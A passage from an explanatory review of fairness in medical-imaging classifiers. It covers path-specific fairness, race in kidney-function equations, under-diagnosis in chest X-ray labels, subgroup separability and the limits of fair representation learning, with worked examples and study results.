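| **It persists** | Age continues to raise the risk of Alzheimer's disease | Nobody improves access to the dermatology clinic |
| **It disappears** | A new scanner shows tumours equally well in all breast tissue | A district stops referring patients late |

A classifier that relies on a difference will make mistakes when that difference disappears, whether or not it was unjust. The hospital with the new scanner has to retrain its classifier even though differences in breast density are not unjust.

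The choice is hardest when an injustice persists. If access to the skin clinic stays unequal, people in group B who arrive with the sign do have a 47.1% chance of disease. A rebalanced classifier would put their risk at 66.7%, and some would have unnecessary biopsies. The uncorrected classifier is better for patients who reach this clinic. But it does nothing for people who never arrive, and a health authority that used its predictions to decide where to open clinics could make access worse. The right choice therefore depends on both the pathway and the decision the prediction will inform.

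A labelling error is never worth keeping just because it persists. If the hospital keeps using the same software, a classifier trained on the software's labels will continue to match them and miss disease in the same patients. The test makes sense only if it is based on the patients' actual condition.

Jones and colleagues' framework has three steps: identify the kind of disparity, judge whether each pathway is fair, then choose a remedy and a measure. In the second step, they consider not only the forecast but also whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference and whether a medical ethicist would approve of using the sensitive information. For the last question, they cite JustEFAB, a 2023 framework by McCradden and colleagues for applying medical ethics and social justice to clinical machine learning. McCradden also co-authored *No Fair Lunch*.

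In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) propose more specific criteria, which they developed while working on an intensive-care warning system. They would weigh the size of a gap, the number of patients it affects and the danger to them, so a small gap may not need correcting even if it is statistically significant. Developers must then choose between minimising the gap and achieving the best possible result for the worst-off group. Only the first goal can favour levelling down.

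### Separating the pathways

Jones and colleagues take the distinction between fair and unfair pathways from earlier work on path-specific fairness. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men because women more often applied to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam regard this effect of sex as fair, whereas rejecting applicants because of their sex would be unfair. Someone who thought the university had underfunded the departments that women preferred could accept the same causal diagram but disagree about which pathways are fair.

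Under a path-specific definition of fairness, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different along the unfair pathways only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* notes that if every pathway from the attribute to the decision counts as unfair, this becomes counterfactual fairness, which allows the attribute no effect on the decision. In decisions about Alzheimer's disease, that would rule out using age.

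Chiappa and Gillam show how to apply the definition to a linear model. Membership of a group (A) affects a score (Y) directly and through two measurements, M and L, and M also affects L. They treat the arrows A → Y and A → M as unfair and A → L as fair. The unfair effect is then

unfair effect = d + m(p + qr)

where d is the strength of A → Y, m of A → M, p of M → Y, q of M → L and r of L → Y. Suppose that d = 2, m = 3, p = 1, q = 0.5 and r = 2. The unfair effect is 2 + 3 × (1 + 1) = 8 points. If A → L has strength 1, the fair pathway adds another 1 × 2 = 2 points. The method subtracts 8 points from the score of each member of the group and leaves the other 2. It also keeps whatever else M and L reveal about the individual, which a method that discards M and L would lose.

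This is much harder with images, because a scan does not come with separate measurements of M and L. Even with those measurements, an unobserved common cause can prevent simple methods from estimating the effect of one pathway. In 2024, Jones and colleagues knew of no method for images that could handle fair and unfair mechanisms at the same time.

Whether a pathway is considered fair also affects how to measure success. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a fairness measure bias-preserving if a classifier that reproduces every label always satisfies it. Equalised odds is one example, and they count 13 such measures among 20 in a 2018 review. A measure that a perfect classifier can fail, such as demographic parity, is bias-transforming. Wachter and colleagues worry that bias-preserving measures perpetuate past inequality, which conflicts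 with the aims of European non-discrimination law. Jones and colleagues recommend bias-preserving measures for fair pathways and bias-transforming ones for unfair pathways.

Neither kind of fairness criterion is safe everywhere. A classifier that reproduced all the wrong labels from the Spanish reports would satisfy equalised odds perfectly. Demographic parity would require the Alzheimer's classifier to give positive answers equally often for old and young patients, although the disease is ten times as common among the older patients in that example.

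Demographic parity can mislead even in the skin clinic, where the pathway is unfair. A classifier that relied only on the visible sign would classify 24% of group A and 17% of group B as positive in the clinic's records, but 24% of both groups in the whole population. Enforcing parity on those records would harm a classifier that already treats the population correctly.

### Race in kidney-function equations

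Medicine has had a similar long dispute over a formula for estimating kidney function. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and a higher level means a lower estimate. American studies found that Black adults had higher creatinine levels on average, so the standard 2009 equation multiplied their estimates by 1.159. If a white patient's estimate was 55, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level would get 63.7. Only the white patient's estimate would be below 60, which usually counts as a sign of chronic kidney disease.

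In Jones and colleagues' terms this is a presentation disparity, because the same kidney function goes with a different blood result in each racial group. The difference persists, so keeping the multiplier would make sense if prediction were the only goal. Its critics object to using race as a category at all. A Brazilian consensus statement, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice*, argues that race is a social concept, that the equation has no place for multiracial people, and that the multiplier can overestimate kidney function and delay a diagnosis. Such a delay matters more because Black Americans have more kidney disease than white Americans but, according to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, are less likely to join a transplant waiting list before their kidneys fail.

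Simply deleting the multiplier would cause a different error. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites evidence that this makes the equation underestimate kidney function in Black adults more. In 2021, researchers therefore refitted the whole equation without race. But if two groups have different average creatinine levels at the same kidney function, a single formula can't be the best fit for both. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that in a multiethnic European population, the new equation led to more diagnoses of kidney disease in people of African descent but was not more accurate overall.

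More diagnoses bring both benefits and harms. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* lists earlier referral to specialists and access to transplant waiting lists among the benefits. But some people may no longer qualify to donate a kidney, and some may lose access to scans that require drugs unsuitable for damaged kidneys. The two sides of the dispute could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about which errors are worse.

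A task force of two American kidney organisations reviewed more than 20 approaches and recommended the 2021 equation. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the task force also recommended wider testing for cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Estimates based on cystatin C do not depend on race, so they avoid the choice between using race and accepting a larger error for one group. The test costs more and is less widely available, but like early scans in the ultrasound example, it addresses a presentation disparity with better data.

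### Evidence that can identify the mechanism

Hospitals would find it easiest to use a test that needs only unlabelled images from them. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test, which compares new images with a reference set from the classifier's validation data. It distinguishes a change in how common the disease is (prevalence shift) from a change in the images (covariate shift) and from a mixture of both.

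The procedure compares the classifier's outputs on the two sets, then features from a second network trained without disease labels. If either differs, it estimates the prevalence in the new set and resamples the reference set to match. If the features no longer differ, only prevalence has changed. If they still differ, the images have changed, and a second comparison of the outputs shows whether prevalence also contributed.

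Roschewitz and colleagues tested this procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating the shifts by resampling real images. With 1,000 new images, it correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. With about 500, it identified 89% of the covariate shifts caused by a change of scanner or image source. Both comparisons are necessary, since comparing the outputs alone detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-rays. Identifying the shift correctly matters because adjusting for prevalence when the images have changed can make a classifier's probabilities much worse.

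The procedure cannot distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the equipment. It would also be of limited use for comparing groups within a dataset. If researchers treated men as the reference set and women as the new one, the procedure would report a covariate shift whether or not the disease itself looked different, because men's and women's chest X-rays look different even when there is no bias. It also cannot detect an annotation disparity, because it uses no labels from the new set.

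Records of how a dataset was made can supply information that the images lack. Referral dates would show that one district sends its patients late, and a note of how each label was produced would show that software had read the Spanish reports. Jones and colleagues call for medical datasets to include such information. Records can show that a policy differed between groups, but not how much of a gap it caused. They are also often incomplete. The intensive-care data that Hoche and colleagues used did not include ethnicity or socio-economic status, so nobody could check the warning system for gaps by either one.

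Knowledge of clinical practice can sometimes expose a labelling problem without any new data. Hoche and colleagues had no direct labels for circulatory failure, so they inferred it from low blood pressure combined with high blood lactate. They realised that this could fail for neurological patients, who often receive drugs to keep their blood pressure up, because the same circulatory failure might not produce the same label in them.

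Relabelling a sample is the most direct way to find an annotation disparity, and the sample can be small if the errors are frequent. In the earlier annotation example, half of the 160 people in group B with the sign and a negative label were sick. If a hospital re-examined ten of them at random, the chance of finding no sick person would be less than one in a thousand. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, it would need to re-examine about 60 people to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. The new labels must also come from a better source, because a second radiologist who reads the same images may make the same mistakes as the first.

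Later outcomes, such as biopsy results or deaths, do not depend on how anyone read the original image, so they can help separate real differences in prevalence from differences in labelling. But hospitals usually follow up the patients they already suspect of being ill. Wachter and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. They conclude that often the only way to find out would be to approve some applicants at random. A hospital could similarly offer a follow-up test to a random sample of patients with negative results, if the test was safe. This would still miss people who never reached the clinic, so researchers would have to examine people outside the skin clinic to find out whether its prevalence gap comes from unequal access.

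## Under-diagnosis in the training labels

The large public collections of chest X-rays use labels that software extracted from radiology reports. If a doctor missed a disease, or the software misread the report, the error became part of the training data. Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. Because nobody knows the correct labels for these collections, some researchers run experiments in which they add the errors deliberately.

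### The dispute over chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images), CheXpert (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 (112,120) separately, and on all three combined. Each collection has a "no finding" label as well as disease labels. The researchers defined the under-diagnosis rate as the share of patients labelled as ill whom the classifier put under "no finding".

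In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three that records race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, the rate was highest among men and patients over 80, but only 37 of its test images from patients over 80 had the "no finding" label.

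The groups with more under-diagnosis also had fewer false alarms. If the classifiers had simply been less reliable for these groups, both kinds of error should have been more common. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore concluded that the classifiers were selectively classifying these patients as healthy, and warned that they could be amplifying under-diagnosis by doctors.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in prevalence could produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, the share of women over 40 with no finding is 7% among white patients and 9% among Asian and Black patients. Among women under 40, it is 15% for white patients, 14% for Asian patients and 21% for Black patients. Suppose a clear-looking X-ray is ten times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones. The chance that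 a patient with such an X-ray is healthy is 43% for a white woman over 40 and 73% for a Black woman under 40. A classifier that can see age and race in the image, and uses a single threshold of 50%, will call only the second woman healthy. It will miss more illness and raise fewer false alarms among young Black women than among older white women, even if every label is correct.

One of the original results fits this explanation. Among patients whom the classifiers called healthy, a smaller share of the women and the young were labelled as ill, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues themselves attribute this to prevalence. They still want equal under-diagnosis rates, because a patient whose illness goes unnoticed misses treatment whatever the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues answer that the cause determines the remedy, because adjusting thresholds can deal with a difference in prevalence but not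 with wrong labels.

A second comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), raised the problem of confounding. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news item in *The Pathologist*, the original researchers accepted several of the criticisms, including those about prevalence and automatic labels, but maintained that the datasets are biased and that this must be addressed before hospitals use such classifiers. A study of newer models, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), found that under-diagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, but it used the same disputed label and so did not settle the matter.

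### Labels taken from reports

The software that labelled MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert uses rules written by experts to find phrases that name a disease in a radiology report, then to classify each disease as present, absent or uncertain. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues counted uncertain and unmentioned diseases as absent, and labelled an image "no finding" if no disease was marked present. Any disease that the software misses therefore makes a false "no finding" label more likely.

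*BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* (2022) gives error rates for similar software, based on two radiologists' check of 1,000 labelled reports. The software recognised 99.3% of the reports with no finding, but only 70.0% of the reports it labelled "no finding" actually had none. It also missed a third of the pneumonias. *CheXclusion* (2020), by some of the researchers behind the 2021 paper, called such labels "silver" at best.

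Whether the errors differ between groups matters more to the dispute. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist reread 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports labelled "no finding", and the label was right for only 64.1% of them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between the sexes or ethnic groups, so the labelling software is an unlikely cause of the gaps between those groups. However, the check could have missed moderate differences. With about 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnicity, two such groups would have had to differ by roughly nine percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

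Accuracy did differ by age, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40, which does not explain why the 2021 study found the most under-diagnosis among the youngest patients. The radiologist also saw only the text of each report, which would not reveal a disease that the doctor who wrote it had overlooked in the X-ray.

### Testing against the same errors

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so their test labels contain the same kinds of error as their training labels. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that these errors can make an unfair classifier look fair and a fair one look unfair. In the earlier annotation example, for instance, 200 of the 1,000 people in group B were sick, but 100 of them had been labelled healthy.

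| Classifier | Sick people found | Under-diagnosis rate, by the labels | False-alarm rate, by the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about everyone | 200 of 200 | 0% | 11.1% |
| Copies the labels | 100 of 200 | 0% | 0% |

The classifier that misses half of the sick patients gets a perfect score. By the 2021 study's definition, the under-diagnosis rate is the same for both.

Bernhardt and colleagues also see a contradiction in the study's reasoning. A gap can be read as under-diagnosis by the classifier only if the test labels are assumed to be largely correct. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely correct too, and the classifier could not have learned under-diagnosis from them. This is a strong objection to the claim that the classifiers learned doctors' bias, but it does not apply to under-diagnosis that arises from correct labels, as in the example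 of the two women.

When Zhang and colleagues compared their classifiers' probabilities with the "no finding" labels, they found no significant difference in calibration between groups. They then compared the probabilities with hospital deaths, which do not depend on the labels. Among patients with the same predicted chance of having no finding, those whose ethnicity was recorded as "other" died more often. Deaths also depend on treatment and on illnesses that a chest X-ray does not show, so the difference is a reason to examine the labels but does not prove them wrong.

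### Subgroup separability

Wrong labels in one group can harm other groups too. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) argue that whether this happens depends on subgroup separability, or how well a classifier can tell a person's group from the image alone. They measure it by the AUC of a network trained to predict the group.

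Their argument starts from the law of total probability. For an image x, a label y and groups a,

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

For an image x, the chance of a positive label is an average of the chances in each group a, weighted by p(a | x), the probability that the person belongs to that group given the image. If the group can be identified from the image, p(a | x) is close to 1 for the correct group and close to 0 for the others, so the network can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, p(a | x) is the group's share of the data, and the same weights apply to everyone.

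Suppose that people with a certain kind of image have a 60% chance of being sick, whichever group they belong to, and that a quarter of the sick people in group B are labelled healthy. People in group B with such an image then have a 45% chance of being labelled sick. A network that fits these data perfectly gives the following estimates.

| What the image reveals | Estimate for group A | Estimate for group B |
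|---|---|---|
| The group | 60% | 45% |
| Nothing; B makes up 40% of the data | 54% | 54% |
| Nothing; B makes up 80% of the data | 48% | 48% |

With a threshold of 50%, the network in the first row misses the sick people in group B. In the second row it finds them, because the correct labels in group A outweigh the wrong ones in group B. In the third row the wrong labels have too much weight, and the network misses the sick people in both groups. Low separability therefore spreads the error across the groups without removing it. A fairness measure can also fail to detect the error, since it affects both groups equally.

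### Corrupting labels on purpose

Jones and colleagues tested the idea on eleven dataset-attribute pairs from five of the MEDFAIR datasets. In each pair, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's sick members as healthy. They trained ten disease classifiers on the corrupted labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on the original labels. The last column of the table follows from the prevalence of disease in each group.

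| Images and dataset | Attribute | Separability (AUC) | Labels made wrong in the affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, PAPILA | Sex | 0.642 | 4.8% |
| Skin, HAM10000 | Sex | 0.723 | 2.9% |
| Skin, HAM10000 | Age | 0.803 | 6.7% |
| Eye, PAPILA | Age | 0.812 | 7.6% |
| Skin, Fitzpatrick17k | Skin tone | 0.891 | 2.6% |
| Chest X-ray, CheXpert | Age | 0.920 | 23.6% |
| Chest X-ray, MIMIC-CXR | Age | 0.930 | 18.7% |
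| Chest X-ray, CheXpert | Race | 0.936 | 22.6% |
| Chest X-ray, MIMIC-CXR | Race | 0.951 | 15.7% |
| Chest X-ray, CheXpert | Sex | 0.980 | 22.8% |
| Chest X-ray, MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 0.986 | 16.8% |

Where separability was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. As separability rose, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group's accuracy was mostly unaffected. The exception was the split by sex in MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy also fell significantly for men, whose labels were correct. Jones and colleagues suggest that the network had learned separate rules for men and women, and so had fewer examples for learning each rule.

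They also tested how much group information the networks had encoded, by freezing each one and training a new last layer to predict the group. Networks trained on corrupted labels had encoded more group information where the images contained more of it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no such relationship.

The results fit the theory, but they do not establish 0.9 as an exact limit. Every pair above it comes from chest X-rays, and every pair below it comes from skin or eye images. Disease is also far more common in the X-ray collections, so relabelling 25% of the sick corrupted a much larger share of the labels. A classifier that copied every error would lose 22.8 points of accuracy among women in CheXpert but only 2.9 among women in HAM10000. PAPILA has 420 images, too few to detect a small loss of accuracy. The experiment therefore cannot fully distinguish the effect of separability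 from the effects of prevalence and dataset size.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided most of this problem by using one collection of mammograms throughout. Their classifier sorted breast tissue into dense and not dense. They divided the images either by the make of the scanner, which a network could identify perfectly (AUC 1.00), or at random into three groups, which it could identify no better than chance (0.50). In one group at a time, they changed the labels to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories. The table gives the true-positive rate in the mislabelled group.

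| Mislabelled group | Correct labels throughout | Wrong training labels, threshold set on correct labels | Wrong training labels, threshold set on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third of the images | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm scanners (2.7% of images) | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE scanners (8.3%) | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic scanners (89.0%) | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

Mislabelling the random group did almost no harm when the threshold was chosen correctly, even though it affected far more images than mislabelling the Fujifilm group. This is good evidence that separability itself matters.

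Wrong labels in the validation set also do harm, as the last column shows. Stanley and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" would get a positive answer. If some of those images are in fact dense, correct positive answers for them count as false alarms, and the threshold has to rise to keep the false-alarm rate at 10%. For Hologic, the higher threshold mattered much more than the errors in the training labels. It also lowered the true-positive rate for the other two makes, to about 0.83 and 0.84.

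### Why the usual methods leave the errors in place

Rebalancing keeps the wrong labels and can increase the error. In the example with 60% and 45%, if the image does not reveal the group, raising group B's share from 40% to 50% lowers everyone's estimate from 54% to 52.5%. Removing group information from the features at best replaces the first row of that table with one of the others, which spreads the error across both groups instead of correcting it. A penalty for unequal error rates uses the wrong labels to calculate those rates.

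In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on segmentation, in which a network outlines an object instead of classifying the whole image. On 30,000 photographs of faces, they shrank a chosen share of the women's outlines and left the men's unchanged. They also used images of cells and of skin lesions, pairing looser outlines with tinted cells and with lesions on darker skin. The table gives the average percentage overlap between the network's outlines and the reference outlines, followed by the gap between groups.

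| Training method | Faces, half of women's outlines shrunk | Cells | Skin lesions, half of darker-skin images given looser outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 / 5.5 | 91.2 / 4.4 | 81.7 / 19.6 |
| Penalty for unequal error rates | 93.0 / 5.7 | 91.9 / 3.6 | 79.8 / 13.9 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 92.4 / 6.7 | 91.8 / 3.7 | 80.3 / 13.9 |
| Loss designed for random label errors | 92.3 / 6.6 | 91.0 / 3.9 | 80.0 / 14.6 |
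| Reference-group method | 96.8 / 0.5 | 91.8 / 3.6 | 85.8 / 6.7 |

None of the eight standard methods narrowed the gap on faces, and the best only matched ordinary training. They helped slightly on cells. On skin lesions they narrowed the gap considerably but lowered the average overlap. Those images have no single correct outline, so it is hard to say how much of the change was a real improvement.

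Parikh and colleagues' reference-group method keeps the group information. During training, the network learns a separate adjustment of its features for each group, so it can represent two styles of outlining. After training, it applies the men's adjustment to every face. One version also ignores the edges of the women's outlines during training, which made little difference on faces. The method depends on knowing which group has the better labels, and it cannot work if every group's labels are wrong.

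The face experiment also shows that testing against wrong labels can mislead. When the researchers shrank 75% of the women's outlines instead of 50%, the gap fell from 11.4 points to 10.0 when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the correct ones.

### Relabelling and modelling the errors

Better software can relabel misread reports, but finding a disease that the radiologist missed takes more work. Stanley and colleagues' results suggest that correcting only the validation labels is sometimes enough. Correct validation labels raised the true-positive rate from 0.518 to 0.898 for the Hologic images, but only from 0.728 to 0.750 for the Fujifilm images, so the Fujifilm training labels would need correcting too.

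Software can help choose which labels to check first. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) estimates how strongly each training example affects a network's predictions, since mislabelled examples tend to have an unusual effect. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in one class, the method found nearly 90% of the errors in handwritten digits. On CheXpert, the mislabelled images had higher influence scores, but the paper reports no comparable detection rate. Parikh and colleagues instead looked for places where a network's confident predictions differed from the outline it had been given. This worked when they had shrunk half of the women's outlines, but less well when they had shrunk all of them, because the network then learned the error as if it were correct.

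The alternative is to correct the probabilities with a model of the errors. If a share e of the sick people in a group are labelled healthy, and no healthy people are labelled sick, then

chance of being sick = chance of a positive label ÷ (1 − e)

In the earlier annotation example, e was 50% in group B, and people with the visible sign had a 33.3% chance of a positive label. Dividing that chance by 0.5 gives the correct 66.7%, whereas rebalancing reached only 52.9%.

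The formula requires the right value of e, and finding it normally requires relabelling a sample. The formula also assumes that the errors are random among the sick people in a group. If doctors miss faint signs more often than obvious ones, a single value of e will overestimate the risk for people with obvious signs and underestimate it for people with faint ones. If group B's labels were all correct, which is also consistent with the records, the formula would double a risk estimate that was already right.

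## Removing group information: a proof and 660 training runs

Relabelling a sample or modelling the label errors requires outside knowledge of how a dataset went wrong. Fair representation learning requires only a record of each patient's group, so it appeals to developers who have a biased dataset and cannot collect a better one. In a 2025 paper, Jones and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions it cannot make a classifier more accurate on test data from the same distribution as the training data. They then trained 660 networks on medical images to find out when it helps on unbiased test data. It helped with only one of the three kinds of bias, which was not the kind they had listed it as a remedy for a year earlier.

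### Effectiveness and harmlessness

Zemel and colleagues, who introduced fair representation learning in 2013, wanted features that lose all information about a person's group "while retaining as much other information as possible". Jones and colleagues define both parts of this aim using mutual information, written I(A; R), which is zero when the features R reveal nothing about the attribute A. Ordinary training learns the features R_ERM, and fair representation learning learns the features R_FRL. As before, Y is the label, X_Z the image features that the condition causes, and X_A the image features that reveal the attribute.

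**Effectiveness** means that there was something to remove and that the method removed it. On the training data, ordinary features reveal the group and fair features do not:

I_train(A; R_ERM) > I_train(A; R_FRL) = 0

**Harmlessness** means that nothing useful went with it. On the test data, the fair features contain as much information about the label as the whole image does:

I_test(Y; R_FRL) = I_test(Y; X_Z, X_A)

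Harmlessness is a weaker requirement than the original aim because it counts only information about one label. Features that are harmless for detecting pneumonia could be useless for detecting a fracture. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) criticises the field for a similar narrowness. Researchers mostly judge fair features on the task used in training, which rewards methods for discarding information irrelevant to that task.

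### The proof

The proof models ordinary training as an ideal learner that has unlimited data, uses every image feature that helps predict the label, and ignores all other features. It also assumes that an image divides into X_Z and X_A.

1. Fair features reveal nothing about the group, and X_A does reveal it. Fair features can therefore depend only on X_Z.
2. If the training data are unbiased, X_A adds nothing to X_Z as a predictor of the label. The ideal learner then ignores X_A, so ordinary features do not reveal the group either.
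3. Effectiveness requires ordinary features that do reveal the group. It is therefore possible only if the training data are biased.
4. The information in the whole image is the sum of what X_Z contains and what X_A adds to it: I_test(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I_test(Y; X_Z) + I_test(Y; X_A | X_Z).
5. Features computed from X_Z cannot contain more information about the label than X_Z itself does, so I_test(Y; R_FRL) ≤ I_test(Y; X_Z).
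6. Harmlessness therefore requires the added term, I_test(Y; X_A | X_Z), to be zero. In other words, the test data must be unbiased.
7. On a same-distribution test, the training and test data are either both biased or both unbiased. Fair features cannot be both effective and harmless.

Removing group information lowers accuracy unless the data are unbiased, in which case there is nothing to remove. The proof doesn't establish the size of the loss, which can be small.

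In the earlier prevalence example, the disease rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. With a threshold of 50%, ordinary training produces a classifier that classifies no one in group B as sick. A classifier that uses the sign but not the group assigns everyone with the sign a 58.5% probability of disease, so it classifies them all as sick. On a same-distribution test, removing group information raises the error rate in group B from 10% to 11%. On an unbiased test, where 20% of both groups are sick, it lowers the error rate in group B from 20% to 12%. Group A's error rate is 12% with both classifiers on both tests.

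### Features that do not separate cleanly

Two steps of the proof are too strong as stated. First, fair features can depend on X_A. A network could recognise a patient's sex and then record heart size as a percentile among patients of that sex. The network uses sex to compute this percentile, but the percentile has the same distribution in men and women, so it does not reveal sex. Second, features that depend only on X_Z can reveal the group. In the earlier example of a radiologist who labels by eye, the dataset is unbiased, but the sign appears in 24% of group A and 7.7% of group B.

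The conclusion still holds, because a shorter argument reaches it without dividing the image. Suppose that fair features are harmless on a same-distribution test. Then they contain all the image's information about the label, so they are enough to calculate the chance of a positive label. Since the features are independent of the group, that chance is too. The ideal learner needs to learn only that chance, so ordinary features would reveal nothing about the group, and removing group information would have no effect.

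This version still assumes the ideal learner. Real networks keep information they do not need, as the network trained only on colour pictures did in the CIFAR-10S study. Removing that information could count as both effective and harmless under the formal definitions, but it would not by itself improve any prediction, because the network was not relying on it.

### Could removal work as regularisation?

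A more practical objection is that removing group information might act as regularisation, meaning a restriction on what a network may learn. A network trained on few images can fit noise, and such a restriction can improve its results on new images. Jones and colleagues concede that this might happen even on unbiased data, if a network is undertrained or has too few examples, but they doubt that it matters much for large networks trained to completion on large datasets.

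Medical datasets are often small, so removing group information might help by acting as regularisation. In the NH-Fair benchmark, the adversarial method LAFTR raised the AUC on Fitzpatrick17k by about a point when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. The proof rules out such a gain in the ideal case, so if the gain was more than chance, regularisation is a likely cause. But RandAugment and a change of optimiser each raised the AUC slightly more without using group information, so developers who want regularisation have simpler ways to get it.

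Jones and colleagues' own runs don't support the idea. When the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, removing group information left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all eleven of their comparisons, including two on a collection of only 420 eye images.

### What equal positive rates cost

When prevalence differs between groups, the theorem behind the earlier minimum for CelebA gives a lower bound on the loss. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier gives positive answers equally often in two groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of positive labels in each group). Features that are independent of the group always lead to equal positive rates, so the bound applies to every form of exact fair representation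 learning, whatever the network.

For the three-line proof, let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' base rates, e₀ and e₁ their error rates, and q the share of positive answers, which is the same in both groups.

1. In each group, the number of errors is at least the difference between the number of positive answers and the number of positive labels. So e₀ ≥ |p₀ − q| and e₁ ≥ |p₁ − q|.
2. The distance from p₀ to q plus the distance from q to p₁ is at least the direct distance from p₀ to p₁.
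3. Therefore e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

With base rates of 20% and 10%, the two error rates add up to at least 10 percentage points. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, so that 200 are sick in group A and 100 in group B, and the classifier calls 150 people sick in each. It must miss at least 50 sick people in group A and raise at least 50 false alarms in group B. If it called 200 people sick in each group, it could avoid all errors in group A but would raise at least 100 false alarms in group B. However the developers divide the errors, at least one group has an error rate of 5% or more.

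The bound does not depend on the size of the groups. If group B were only 5% of the patients, a classifier could make all 10 points of error in that group and still be right about 99.5% of patients. The bound also weakens if the positive rates are only roughly equal. By the same reasoning, a gap of 4 points would lower the minimum from 10 points to 6.

Zhao and Gordon also prove a more encouraging theorem. If the best decision rule for one group is close to the best rule for the other, fair features lead to similar error rates in both. Those error rates can still be high, so the theorem does not rule out levelling down. It also excludes many of the cases that matter here, because the best rules differ when the presentation or annotation disparity is large.

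Jones and colleagues' proof covers any departure from an unbiased dataset, but only the bound gives an amount, and only for one kind of departure. Neither result limits what removing group information can achieve when the bias disappears at test time.

### Three biases, eleven comparisons

To study that situation, Jones and colleagues reused the five medical datasets and eleven dataset-attribute pairs from their 2023 work on separability, which is how well a network can tell a person's group from the image. They treated the original datasets as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set. The changes all affected sick people in one group: women, non-white patients, patients aged 60 or over, or people whose skin type was in the darker half.

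| Injected bias | What happened to half of the sick people in the affected group |
|---|---|
| Presentation disparity | Their images became less sharp |
| Prevalence disparity | They disappeared from the training data |
| Annotation disparity | They received the label "healthy" |

They trained networks with ordinary training, the adversarial method from *Learning Not to Learn*, and the class-conditional method of Zhao and colleagues, which hides the group only among people with the same label. Eleven pairs, four versions of each training set, three methods and five random starting points make 660 runs. They compared the accuracy of removal with that of ordinary training, separately for each group, on the unaltered test images.

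Removing group information helped most under presentation disparities, where it raised the affected group's accuracy by only a few points when separability was high. It helped little under prevalence and annotation disparities. When separability was low, it reduced accuracy whatever the bias, by nearly 30 points in the worst case. Even when the researchers trained and tested on the original data, the worst loss was about 20 points.

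That last figure is too large for the proof to explain. If the original data are unbiased, an ideal learner has no group information to remove and should lose nothing. Either the data contained natural differences between the groups, or the adversarial training damaged features it did not need to change. Jones and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation. They suggest that when group information is hard to extract, it may be more entangled with the signs of disease, so removing it damages those signs too.

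The class-conditional method followed the same pattern in the appendix, and its losses at low separability were at least as severe.

### Separability or type of image?

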